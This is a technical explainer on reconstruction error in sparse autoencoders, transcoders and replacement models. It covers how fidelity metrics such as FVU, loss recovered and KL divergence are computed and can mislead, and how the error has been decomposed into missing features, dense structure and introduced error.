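# Reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and how far it limits predictions of model behavior

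## What sparse dictionaries rebuild and what they leave out

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are auxiliary neural networks trained to interpret a language model's internal activity, which is a long list of unlabeled numbers. They rewrite this list as a sum of a few features. Each feature is a learned direction in the space of possible activity. It is active on few inputs, and people can often describe it in words, such as "this text is in French".

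The sum almost never matches the original activity exactly, and the difference is the reconstruction error. It is informally called dark matter, the term *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses for the variation in a model's activity that the features leave unexplained.

Researchers assemble features into a readable copy of the model and study the copy in place of the original. This makes reconstruction error more than the minor nuisance it would be if people only browsed features. Researchers want to use the copy to predict, for instance, which word the original will produce on a new prompt, or how its answer will change if someone suppresses a concept inside it. How well can the copy predict what the model will do if it misses part of the model's activity?

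### The activity in question

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It keeps one vector per token position, called the residual stream, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A typical layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention carries information between positions, so the vector at "it" can receive information from a noun several words back. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get values for a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size.

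Both parts add their output to the stream and overwrite nothing. The stream after layer $\ell$ is therefore the starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right).$$

This additivity makes analysis much easier, but it also means that an error at layer 3 stays in the sum and becomes part of the input to every later layer unless something cancels it.

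Single neurons are usually hard to interpret, because many respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed an explanation. A space with many dimensions has room for far more almost perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a network can give each concept a direction and store more concepts than it has neurons. The drawback is interference, since one active concept looks like slight activity in concepts whose directions overlap slightly with its own. Interference matters less when concepts are rare, because two overlapping concepts are seldom active together. The paper showed this in a tiny network that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were sparse, it stored more than two, in directions that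 were not all perpendicular.

Barez and colleagues stress that it is still a hypothesis that large language models work this way. Neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons, and the methods below can turn up describable features even where there is no superposition. The methods are built on the assumption that the activity is a sum of a few directions, so we should expect error wherever it isn't.

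### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model, encodes it as a much longer list of feature activations $z$, most of them zero, and decodes that list back into a vector of the original size:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{SAE}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the columns together are the dictionary. The dictionary is wide. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with roughly 16,000 to a million features each, of which they aimed to have between 10 and 150 active at a time. The average number of active features per token is called L0. (The width is a setting that the researcher picks. It is no count of the concepts in the model, a point that Shi, Li and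 colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, are careful to make.)

The function $\sigma$ determines which features stay active, and two versions are common. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used it for a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each feature its own learned threshold, leaving values above it unchanged and setting values below it to zero.

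Training minimizes a loss with two terms,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \text{SAE}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where the left term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and $S$ penalizes activity in $z$. In early SAEs $S$ was the sum of the feature activations (the L1 penalty). JumpReLU SAEs use the plain count of active features. TopK needs no penalty, since $k$ fixes the count by force. The reconstruction error is the vector inside the left term,

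$$e(x) = x - \text{SAE}(x).$$

### A small example

Take an activation with three dimensions, $x = (3, 2, 1)$, and a dictionary of four features with these directions, each of length 1:

- $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$
- $d_2 = (0, 0.8, 0.6)$
- $d_3 = (0, 0.6, -0.8)$
- $d_4 = (-0.6, 0, 0.8)$

Let the encoder measure how far $x$ extends along each direction, and set the biases to zero. The four values are 3, 2.2, 0.4 and −1. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps 3 and 2.2. (JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 would keep the same two.) The decoder then adds up

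$$3\,d_1 + 2.2\,d_2 = (3,\ 1.76,\ 1.32),$$

and the error is

$$e(x) = (3, 2, 1) - (3,\ 1.76,\ 1.32) = (0,\ 0.24,\ -0.32).$$

The squared length of the reconstruction error is $0.0576 + 0.1024 = 0.16$, compared with 14 for $x$, so the two features recover nearly 99% of the squared length of $x$.

The error is exactly $0.4\,d_3$. The dictionary contains the direction $d_3$, but the limit of two active features kept it out of the reconstruction. Allowing a third active feature would reduce the error to zero.

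### Why some error is the normal outcome

A penalty on the number of active features has the same effect. Suppose each active feature adds $\lambda = 0.2$ to the loss. With two features the loss is $0.16 + 0.4 = 0.56$, and with three it is $0 + 0.6 = 0.60$, so the optimum leaves out $d_3$. When the features are perpendicular, the optimum drops any component whose squared length is below $\lambda$, so even a perfectly trained SAE will leave that component out.

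The L1 penalty discourages extra features, but it also shrinks the activations of the features that remain. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the loss is lowest when 0.4 is subtracted from each activation, which gives 2.6, 1.8 and 0. The same two features are active as before, but the squared error is now 0.48, three times as large. Researchers call this shrinkage, and TopK and JumpReLU were developed partly to avoid it. Both remove the shrinkage, but the conflict between few features and small error remains. Rajamanoharan and colleagues state that, for SAEs in general, reducing the number of active features typically worsens the reconstruction if the training method and dictionary size stay the same.

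Allowing more active features would reduce the error, but a description with thousands of active features per token is about as hard to read as the raw vector. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions of the activation. In the example above, three features reconstruct three dimensions with no error.

The other way to reduce the error is to widen the dictionary, which makes room for more specialized features. This helps, but apparently only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries as a function of width and the number of active features, $k$. The fit improved substantially when they included a term that does not shrink with width. At $k = 32$, their fitted constants put this floor at about 0.20 of the error from always guessing the average activation. The floor shouldn't be taken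 too literally because, as they point out, an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild everything with a single active feature by holding a separate direction for every possible activation, though such a dictionary would be useless. Still, over the sizes trained so far, the error falls slowly and shows no sign of approaching zero.

### From states to computations: transcoders

An SAE describes the model's state at one place by identifying the features active there. A second SAE can do the same one layer later, but neither shows how the earlier features led to the later ones. An MLP with many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, lies between the two sets.

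Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, dealt with this by changing the target of the training. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it receives the *input* of an MLP and has to produce the MLP's *output*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

A transcoder's reconstruction error is $\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$. Because the transcoder receives the MLP's input but not its output, it can get the computation wrong as well as fail to represent the result. An SAE can only fail in the second way, because it receives the vector it has to reconstruct.

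Transcoders give a simple account of how features affect each other. When feature $i$ in one transcoder feeds feature $j$ in a later one directly through the residual stream, its contribution is the activation of $i$ times the dot product of $i$'s decoder direction with $j$'s encoder direction. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so one can compute it once for all prompts. Shi and colleagues give a warning that matters directly for forecasting: the dot product is a property of the transcoder and describes the model only as far as the transcoder approximates the MLP, and the derivation does not bound how much the approximation error affects the result.

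Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which kind each was, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In Dunefsky and colleagues' tests on three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders matched or beat SAEs at the same sparsity. Shi and colleagues report that in Google's first Gemma Scope release, transcoders were strictly worse across six layers of a 2-billion-parameter model, and they mention uneven tuning as a possible reason.

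A per-layer transcoder writes only to the layer whose MLP it imitates. If a concept persists through seven layers, seven transcoders may each have to learn it again. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids this repetition. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each feature read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is then a sum over all the layers up to it,

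$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. Training adds up the squared errors of all layers, plus a penalty that levels off as a feature grows stronger and so comes close to counting active features.

CLTs take a lot of compute and memory because each layer needs a separate decoder matrix for itself and for every later layer. A model with 17 MLP layers needs 153 decoder matrices, compared with 17 for per-layer transcoders. McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

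### The replacement model

Once every MLP in a model has a transcoder, the transcoders can replace all the MLPs. The result is the readable copy from the opening question, which Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. Attention works as before, and everything the MLPs used to compute now passes through readable features.

Errors accumulate from layer to layer in this copy. The transcoder at layer 1 reconstructs its MLP's output imperfectly, so the residual stream that reaches layer 2 is slightly off. The transcoder at layer 2 was trained on the original model's activity, so it now receives unfamiliar inputs and adds an error of its own. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three tests that differ in how far errors can spread. The first replaces a single MLP and leaves the rest of the model alone. The second replaces all of the MLPs but gives each transcoder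 the clean stream from the original model. The third replaces all of them and lets the errors propagate. A transcoder that copied its MLP exactly would score about the same in all three tests, so a gap between the scores is a sign of unfaithful copying.

Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model from their largest CLT for an 18-layer model and let its errors propagate. They tested it on prompts that the original model gets right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy cases. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts. For close study, they therefore use a *local* replacement model, which adds the errors back in as constants and applies to only one prompt.

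### Measuring a change in the output

Agreement on the top token is a coarse test, and most studies use one of two finer ones. Both compare probabilities.

Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts real text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. No model predicts text perfectly, so cross-entropy is above zero even when no activations are replaced. The relevant quantity is therefore the downstream loss, which is the rise in cross-entropy when reconstructions replace the true activations.

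KL divergence leaves the real text out and compares the two sets of probabilities directly. If the original model gives probabilities $p$ and the altered one gives $q$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero only if the two agree on every token that could come next.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "yes" and "no". The original model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the altered model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence is $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.4)$, or about 0.09 nats. The cross-entropy loss depends on which token comes next. It rises from 0.22 to 0.51 if the token is "yes", but falls from 1.61 to 0.92 if it is "no", because the altered model gives "no" a higher probability.

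If "yes" follows 80% of the time, as the original model predicts, the average loss rises by 0.09 nats, the same as the KL divergence. But if "yes" follows only 60% of the time, the altered model's loss is about 0.10 nats lower than the original's, while the KL divergence is still 0.09. Top-token agreement is perfect in both cases because both models favor "yes".

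## Three different measures of what is unexplained

When researchers say that some percentage of a model is "unexplained", they can mean one of three things. The first is the share of variance in the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. The second is how much worse the model's output gets when the reconstruction replaces the true activation. The third, used in circuit tracing, is the share of influence, for a single prompt, that passes through error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoders missed.

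Shi and colleagues collected published figures for dark matter and warn that they are not interchangeable. In the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, SAEs left at most 35% of the variance unexplained. Another figure, about 75%, is the share of prompts on which researchers felt that circuit tracing had not given them a satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku. This figure fits none of the three meanings above. The two percentages can't be used to compare how well the models are understood, because the first is a ratio of squared distances and the second is a share of prompts. Converting one into the other would require knowing how much each missing piece of activation matters for the output, which neither percentage measures.

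### Variance in the activations

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE with the crudest possible guess, which is to predict the average activation $\bar{x}$ every time:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \text{SAE}(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than predicting the average activation every time. Many papers report "variance explained", which is 1 minus the FVU.

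FVU gives each direction a weight in proportion to its variance, and in many models a single direction has most of it. The cause is massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions and at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. If that direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

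$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} \approx (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}},$$

where $\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ covers all the other directions. When $w_1$ is close to 1, the total is tiny no matter how badly the SAE does elsewhere. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

The size of this effect in released SAEs depends on how researchers prepare the activations. In Gemma Scope 2, the FVU outside the dominant direction is typically 2.1 times the total FVU. In Qwen-Scope, it is about 99 times the total, but Qwen-Scope's developers had removed extreme activations from the training data. When Delisle and Tan also removed them from the test data (about 0.8% of activations), the ratio fell to about 1.03. For one set of GPT-2 SAEs, they found a ratio of 10.9 on raw activations and 1.03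 on normalized ones. An FVU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it covers and whether the researchers normalized the activations.

### From variance to loss

Suppose we have a trustworthy FVU. Does it tell us how much the model's predictions will suffer? Joseph Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, published SAEs for the input of each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, a model with a cross-entropy of about 3.3 nats on ordinary web text. He inserted one SAE at a time and measured the loss again. Five of the twelve results show the pattern:

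| SAE at the input of layer | Variance explained | Cross-entropy with the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 3.48 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 3.57 |

The SAE at layer 3 leaves about 3% of the variance unexplained and raises the loss by 0.18 nats. The one at layer 9 leaves about 8% unexplained but raises the loss by only 0.15 nats. So the increase in loss can't be calculated from the unexplained variance alone, even within one small model and one training recipe.

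Among similar SAEs, squared error can predict how much the model's output changes. Gao and colleagues varied the width of their SAEs while keeping the number of active features fixed, and found that both the KL divergence and the rise in cross-entropy followed a clean power law in the squared error. But the curve differed between activation functions, and TopK SAEs harmed the model's predictions less at the same squared error. The relationship could also break down when they changed the number of active features after training.

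### Loss recovered and its baseline

A rise of 0.15 nats is hard to judge by itself, so many papers turn it into a percentage called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{original}}$ is the cross-entropy of the unmodified model, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the cross-entropy when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the cross-entropy when researchers ablate the activation by some standard method. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction does not increase cross-entropy on average. A score of 0 means that it increases cross-entropy as much as ablation does, and the score is negative if the increase is larger than that.

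The usual way to destroy the activation is to set it to zero. Take a model with a loss of 2 nats, which rises to 3 with the SAE and to 13 with the activation at zero. The loss recovered is

$$\frac{13 - 3}{13 - 2} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 91\%.$$

The SAE has raised the model's loss by a full nat, which means the probability of the correct next token has fallen by a factor of about 2.7 (taking the geometric mean over tokens). The score is high despite this because the baseline is so poor. Zeroing the residual stream gives a higher loss here than the 10.8 nats that a model would get by ignoring its input and giving equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens.

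Mean ablation, a milder baseline, replaces the activation with its average over a dataset, which removes only what varies between inputs. If mean ablation gave a loss of 7 in this example, the same SAE would score $(7-3)/(7-2) = 80\%$. The mean is arguably the fairer comparison, especially for the residual stream, though it depends on the dataset used to compute it. Shi and colleagues note that SAEBench, a standard suite of tests for SAEs, uses zero ablation, while other researchers argue for the mean, and that the two scores should be interpreted separately.

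The choice of baseline matters when someone reads the percentage as the share of the model that the SAE has captured. It doesn't affect the ranking of SAEs at the same place in the same model, because changing the baseline only rescales their scores.

Zero ablation is still common. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it, and so does *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which studies a model of the board game Othello. Scores near the top of the scale can also hide real differences between dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same loss recovered, 0.961, for SAEs trained on 25 million, 50 million and 500 million tokens. From the smallest training set to the largest, the average number of active features fell from 331 to 268, and an automated score for how well words describe the features rose from 0.72 to 0.78.

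### What a rise in loss is worth

Bloom called his reconstruction scores "pretty good". In the discussion below the post, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq objected that the 0.3-nat rise in loss from inserting a single SAE is substantial. It is roughly the difference in loss between the Pythia language models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters. Bushnaq added that inserting SAEs at all layers at once could be worse, since the errors might add up.

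Another participant thought this was probably about right but pointed out that the two losses came from different text and tokenizers, so they weren't directly comparable. Bloom accepted the main point and proposed saying instead that the scores were good compared with his own earlier SAEs.

Gao and colleagues inserted their largest SAE into GPT-4, measured the loss, and estimated that a language model without an SAE would need about 10% of GPT-4's training compute to reach the same loss. Measured against zero ablation, the same SAE had a loss recovered of 98.2%. Both numbers describe the same rise in loss, but the compute figure seems more informative to me because it compares the result with a working language model rather than one broken by zero ablation.

 

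Unlike raw nats, the measure also accounts for the growing amount of compute needed for each further reduction in loss. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 nats therefore corresponds to far more lost training compute than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. However, the conversion requires a series of smaller models from the same family and a precise curve fitted to their losses. The measure also doesn't show which abilities have degraded. GPT-4 with an SAE inserted may have the same average loss as a much smaller model and still make quite different mistakes.

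These figures are from 2024. Gemma Scope 2, from 2025, uses FVU and the plain rise in cross-entropy as its main fidelity measures. McDougall and colleagues found that the rise was consistently larger for residual-stream SAEs than for SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although FVU was about the same in all three places. Delisle and Tan also use the plain rise. Reporting nats avoids the baseline problem, but without converting them to compute, it is hard to tell how much the 10% figure has changed since 2024. McDougall and colleagues say the field has no consensus on what makes a measure of SAE quality reliable.

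### How reliable the measurements are

A metric should at least be stable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and saved checkpoints of each throughout training. For every metric in SAEBench, he divided the spread between the four SAEs by the random fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for squared error and variance explained, 10.4 for KL divergence and 8.4 for cross-entropy, but only 1.8 for automated interpretability scores. In a harder test with four very similar SAEs, only 7 of 34 metrics distinguished them with any confidence, including the reconstruction metrics.

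The measures in this section are precise by the standards of the field, but as Chanin points out, a score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Low FVU is evidence of good reconstruction and much weaker evidence that the SAE has found the right features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial activations with 3,200 known feature directions. Two types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, yet their dictionaries contained close matches for only 3 of the directions.

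Details of the evaluation code also affect the measured loss. One reader tried to reproduce Bloom's results and got much higher losses. Bloom repeated the measurement on more data and stood by his numbers, and a third person got results closer to his. The participants suspected that the discrepancy came from differences in tokenization and in the handling of padding, the filler tokens that bring texts to equal length.

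### When cross-entropy stays level

Even an accurate measurement of cross-entropy can miss a change in the model's behavior. Let $t_i$ be the frequency with which token $i$ really comes next in a given context. If the original model gives probabilities $p$ and the altered one gives $q$, the average rise in cross-entropy there is

$$\Delta\text{CE} = \sum_i t_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

KL divergence is the same sum weighted by $p_i$ instead of $t_i$. With the weights $t_i$, positive and negative terms can cancel completely even when the two models disagree, which cannot happen with KL divergence.

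Suppose the original model gives "tea" a probability of 0.5, "coffee" 0.4 and "juice" 0.1, and the altered model swaps the probabilities of "coffee" and "juice". If those two words are equally common in real text at this point, the cross-entropy does not change, but the KL divergence between the two models is $0.4\ln 4 - 0.1\ln 4$, or about 0.42 nats. Anyone who used the altered model to forecast the original would expect "juice" four times as often as the original produces it.

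Changes in loss also cancel between contexts. If the loss rises by 0.9 nats on a tenth of all tokens and falls by 0.1 nats on the rest, the average loss does not change. Changes cannot cancel this way in the average KL divergence, so it is the better measure for predicting the model's output rather than the text.

### Whether every difference is worth explaining

One can also argue that KL divergence is too strict. Shifting probability from "big" to "large" increases it as much as shifting the same amount from "guilty" to "innocent", but only the second shift matters to someone forecasting a verdict. Some of the missing activity may not be worth explaining either. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations might contain unstructured noise, which would help explain the floor in their fitted error.

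In the discussion of Bloom's SAEs, one participant described studying a circuit using an SAE with about 50 active features and keeping only the 10 strongest on each prompt. This worked better than using an SAE with 10 active features from the start, which suggests that the weaker features weren't needed for that task. But another participant had looked at an attention head that attends to "Mary" and not to "John". The three strongest features were enough to preserve this behavior, but preserving it took more features when "Martha" replaced "John". Features that look like noise in an easy case can therefore carry information needed in a harder one.

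A more general defense of SAEs in the same discussion was that loss over all text matters only if the aim is to copy the whole model. Explaining a narrow task or monitoring for one kind of behavior may not require low loss on all text. Bushnaq replied that good reconstruction is too easy to get on a narrow set of inputs. For a single token, one linear map can reproduce the entire network, but that map would be useless on any other input. His opponent answered that some explanations of narrow tasks have generalized fairly well, even to adversarial examples, and that large models may consist of many separate heuristics.

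Bushnaq's argument is stronger for forecasting than for monitoring a known behavior, because forecasts are most useful on untested prompts. A low loss on a narrow set of prompts is a reason to trust the copy on similar prompts. How much further it can be trusted depends on whether the missing activity is noise or structure that the model would use on other prompts.

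## What the reconstruction error consists of

Noise and structure can both end up in the error, and so can mistakes about features that the SAE has already learned. Engels and colleagues separate these possibilities with a simple model of an activation. It is a sum of features plus a dense part, which covers anything that a few directions can't describe:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i + \text{Dense}(x).$$

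Here $y_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $w_i$ is its strength, which is zero on most inputs. Suppose an SAE learns only the $m$ most common features and gets their directions and strengths slightly wrong, as $\hat y_i$ and $\hat w_i$. The error is then

$$e(x) = \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} w_i\,y_i \;+\; \text{Dense}(x) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(w_i\,y_i - \hat w_i\,\hat y_i\right).$$

The first sum contains the features missing from the dictionary. The last sum is introduced error, which comes from how the SAE handles features that are in its dictionary. In a real model, researchers can observe only the total error, so they have to use its behavior to infer how much each sum contributes.

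### What each source predicts

If missing features make up most of the error, wider dictionaries should reduce it, and they should pick up the common features first. There is good evidence that common features are learned first. Engels and colleagues cite work on Claude 3 Sonnet in which the frequency of a chemical element, city, animal or food predicted whether the dictionary had a feature for it. In one version of their experiment with 3,200 known directions, Korznikov and colleagues made some features much more common than others. The SAEs found 7 to 9% of the directions, and Shi and colleagues note that almost all of these were among the most frequent.

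Dense structure should stay in the error at any practical width, because a sum of a few directions can't approximate something that varies along thousands of directions at once. Random noise is the extreme case, but the model may use other kinds of dense structure.

Curved features are harder to classify. Shi and colleagues describe a model whose running count of characters follows a curve through activation space. An SAE can only approximate a curve with many straight directions. For example, if a quantity moves around a circle and the SAE has one active feature for it at a time, the average squared error is about 5% of the squared radius with 8 evenly spaced directions and about 1.3% with 16. Adding directions can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, but it uses more of the dictionary to represent a single quantity.

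The error declines more slowly when the curved set has more dimensions. For a set with $p$ dimensions, the squared error falls roughly as the number of directions to the power $-2/p$. At $p = 6$ the exponent is about $-0.33$, close to what researchers measure for whole SAEs (see below). A slow decline with width could therefore come from many rare features or from a smaller number of curved ones.

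Introduced error can arise when the encoder shrinks feature strengths, selects the wrong features, or drops weak ones to stay within its limit on active features. Some features may also be dead, meaning that they never activate, which makes the dictionary effectively narrower than its nominal width. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead features without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE with them. If the encoder is the main cause, computing better activations for the same dictionary should remove much of the error.

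### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error a linear regression can predict. They used the open SAEs from Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and from Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and discarded the first 200 tokens of each passage. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of the remaining activations and tested it on the other 97,000 or so.

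One regression fitted the matrix $B$ that brings $Bx$ closest to the error vector $e(x)$. Its $R^2$, the share of the error's variance it predicts on the test data, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, with lower values for SAEs with wider dictionaries and more active features. At 0.72, a single fixed matrix applied to the same activation that the SAE received recovers most of what the SAE missed. This suggests that the SAE mostly fails to learn whole regions of activation space.

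The other regression predicted only the squared length of the error, $\lVert e(x)\rVert^2$, from the activation. Engels and colleagues report an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95, although the first few and last few layers came out lower. Simpler predictors did worse: the identity of the token, the number of active features, the length of the activation and the model's loss on that token. (Token identity did win in the first few layers, where the model has not yet mixed in much context.)

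A linear function can sometimes predict the squared length of a sum of features. Suppose two perpendicular features, $y_1$ and $y_2$, have strengths of 2 and 3 whenever they are active. The squared length of their sum is 4, 9 or 13, depending on which are active. The dot product of the activation with the vector $a = 2y_1 + 3y_2$ is also 4, 9 or 13, so the linear prediction is perfect. The prediction gets worse when the strengths vary or the features overlap, but a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular features should still have a fairly predictable squared length. Engels and colleagues take the high $R^2$ as a sign that much of the error consists of such features.

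They also compared SAEs of different widths on the same tokens. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they predicted a larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error by a single constant. This worked well, though less well the further apart the two widths were. Large SAEs therefore mostly have their largest errors on the same tokens as small ones, and widening the dictionary lowers the error by a similar proportion on most tokens.

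### Linear and nonlinear error

The regression on the error vector gives a natural way to divide it:

$$e(x) = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{e(x) - Bx}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

Engels and colleagues argue that the linear part of the error consists mostly of missing features and dense structure, and that the SAE itself introduces most of the nonlinear part. Because the SAE is a nonlinear function of $x$, a linear map from $x$ should predict the errors it introduces poorly.

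In the middle layers, for SAEs with about the same number of active features, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. The same pattern appeared for individual tokens. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, though there were too few SAEs to be sure.

To see whether the parts differ in content, they trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one SAE with about 16,000 features and 60 active per token. The two parts were about equally large in that SAE. The new SAEs had an FVU of 0.54 on the linear part and 0.59 on the nonlinear part. They then had Llama 3.1 70B describe 1,000 random features from each new SAE and use the descriptions to predict where the features activate. The features from the linear part scored about 5 percentage points higher. Across 329 SAEs, the squared length of the nonlinear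 part was also harder to predict from the activation. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

These differences are all in the same direction, but the ones between the two new SAEs are small. If the linear error consisted mostly of sparse features, one might expect a new SAE to reconstruct much more than 46% of the error's variance. The remaining features could be rare, in which case an SAE would need a wider dictionary or more data to find them. The experiment can't distinguish between many rare features and a linear part that is largely dense.

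Engels and colleagues tested their interpretation on data where they knew the answer. They used an SAE's own output as the activation, since it is a sparse sum of known directions, and passed it through the SAE again. They removed features from the dictionary to imitate missing ones, added random noise to the input to imitate dense structure, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. The estimate of dense structure had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise. The cross-correlations were 0.14 and 0.10.

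However, when they replaced the SAE's directions with random ones, the method gave misleading estimates even without noise. They suspect that random vectors lack some of the structure of SAE features. This is plausible, but it means that the method depends on the SAE's features resembling the model's true ones.

### What a predictable error doesn't prove

An error can be perfectly linear and contain no missing features. An SAE that always returned $0.9x$ would leave an error of $0.1x$, and the regression would reach an $R^2$ of 1. The same would happen if the SAE ignored a set of dimensions that held pure noise, because a matrix can pick out those dimensions exactly. Linear predictability therefore shows that the missing activity follows the activation in a simple way, but not that anyone could interpret it.

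Engels and colleagues tested whether the regression had only learned to undo shrinkage. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, so some shrinkage remains. If the regression had learned only to undo it, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The measured similarity was around 0.5, so shrinkage alone does not explain the prediction.

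Nonlinear error can also contain good features. Suppose a JumpReLU SAE has a threshold of 0.5 for some feature. At a strength of 0.4, the feature's whole contribution stays in the error, and at 0.6 none of it does. As the strength increases, the error along this direction rises to 0.5 and then drops to zero. Because this relationship isn't linear, a regression will count part of the error as nonlinear, even though the dictionary contains the feature and someone may have described it well.

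Shi and colleagues also warn that the published $R^2$ for the error vector is an average over coordinates, which gives each coordinate the same weight no matter how much it varies. Suppose an error has two coordinates, with variances of 9 and 1. If the regression predicts 90% of the first coordinate's variance and 10% of the second's, the average $R^2$ is 0.5, but the regression predicts 82% of the total variance. If the percentages are swapped, the average is still 0.5, but it predicts only 18% of the total. So the statement that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable may not be true of its total variance.

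### How much of the error comes from the encoder

Gao and colleagues tested the encoder by keeping its choice of active features and adjusting only their strengths to minimize the squared error. With SAEs trained under an L1 penalty, the adjustment mostly raised the strengths, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. With TopK SAEs, the adjustments were smaller and did not tend to raise the strengths. Reconstruction improved noticeably in both cases, so the encoders' strengths are inaccurate even without shrinkage.

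Engels and colleagues also replaced the encoder with a search algorithm, inference-time gradient pursuit, which chooses the features as well as their strengths. It starts with no features, adds the one whose direction best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, updates the strengths, and repeats until it has used as many features as the encoder did. On the SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, it reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

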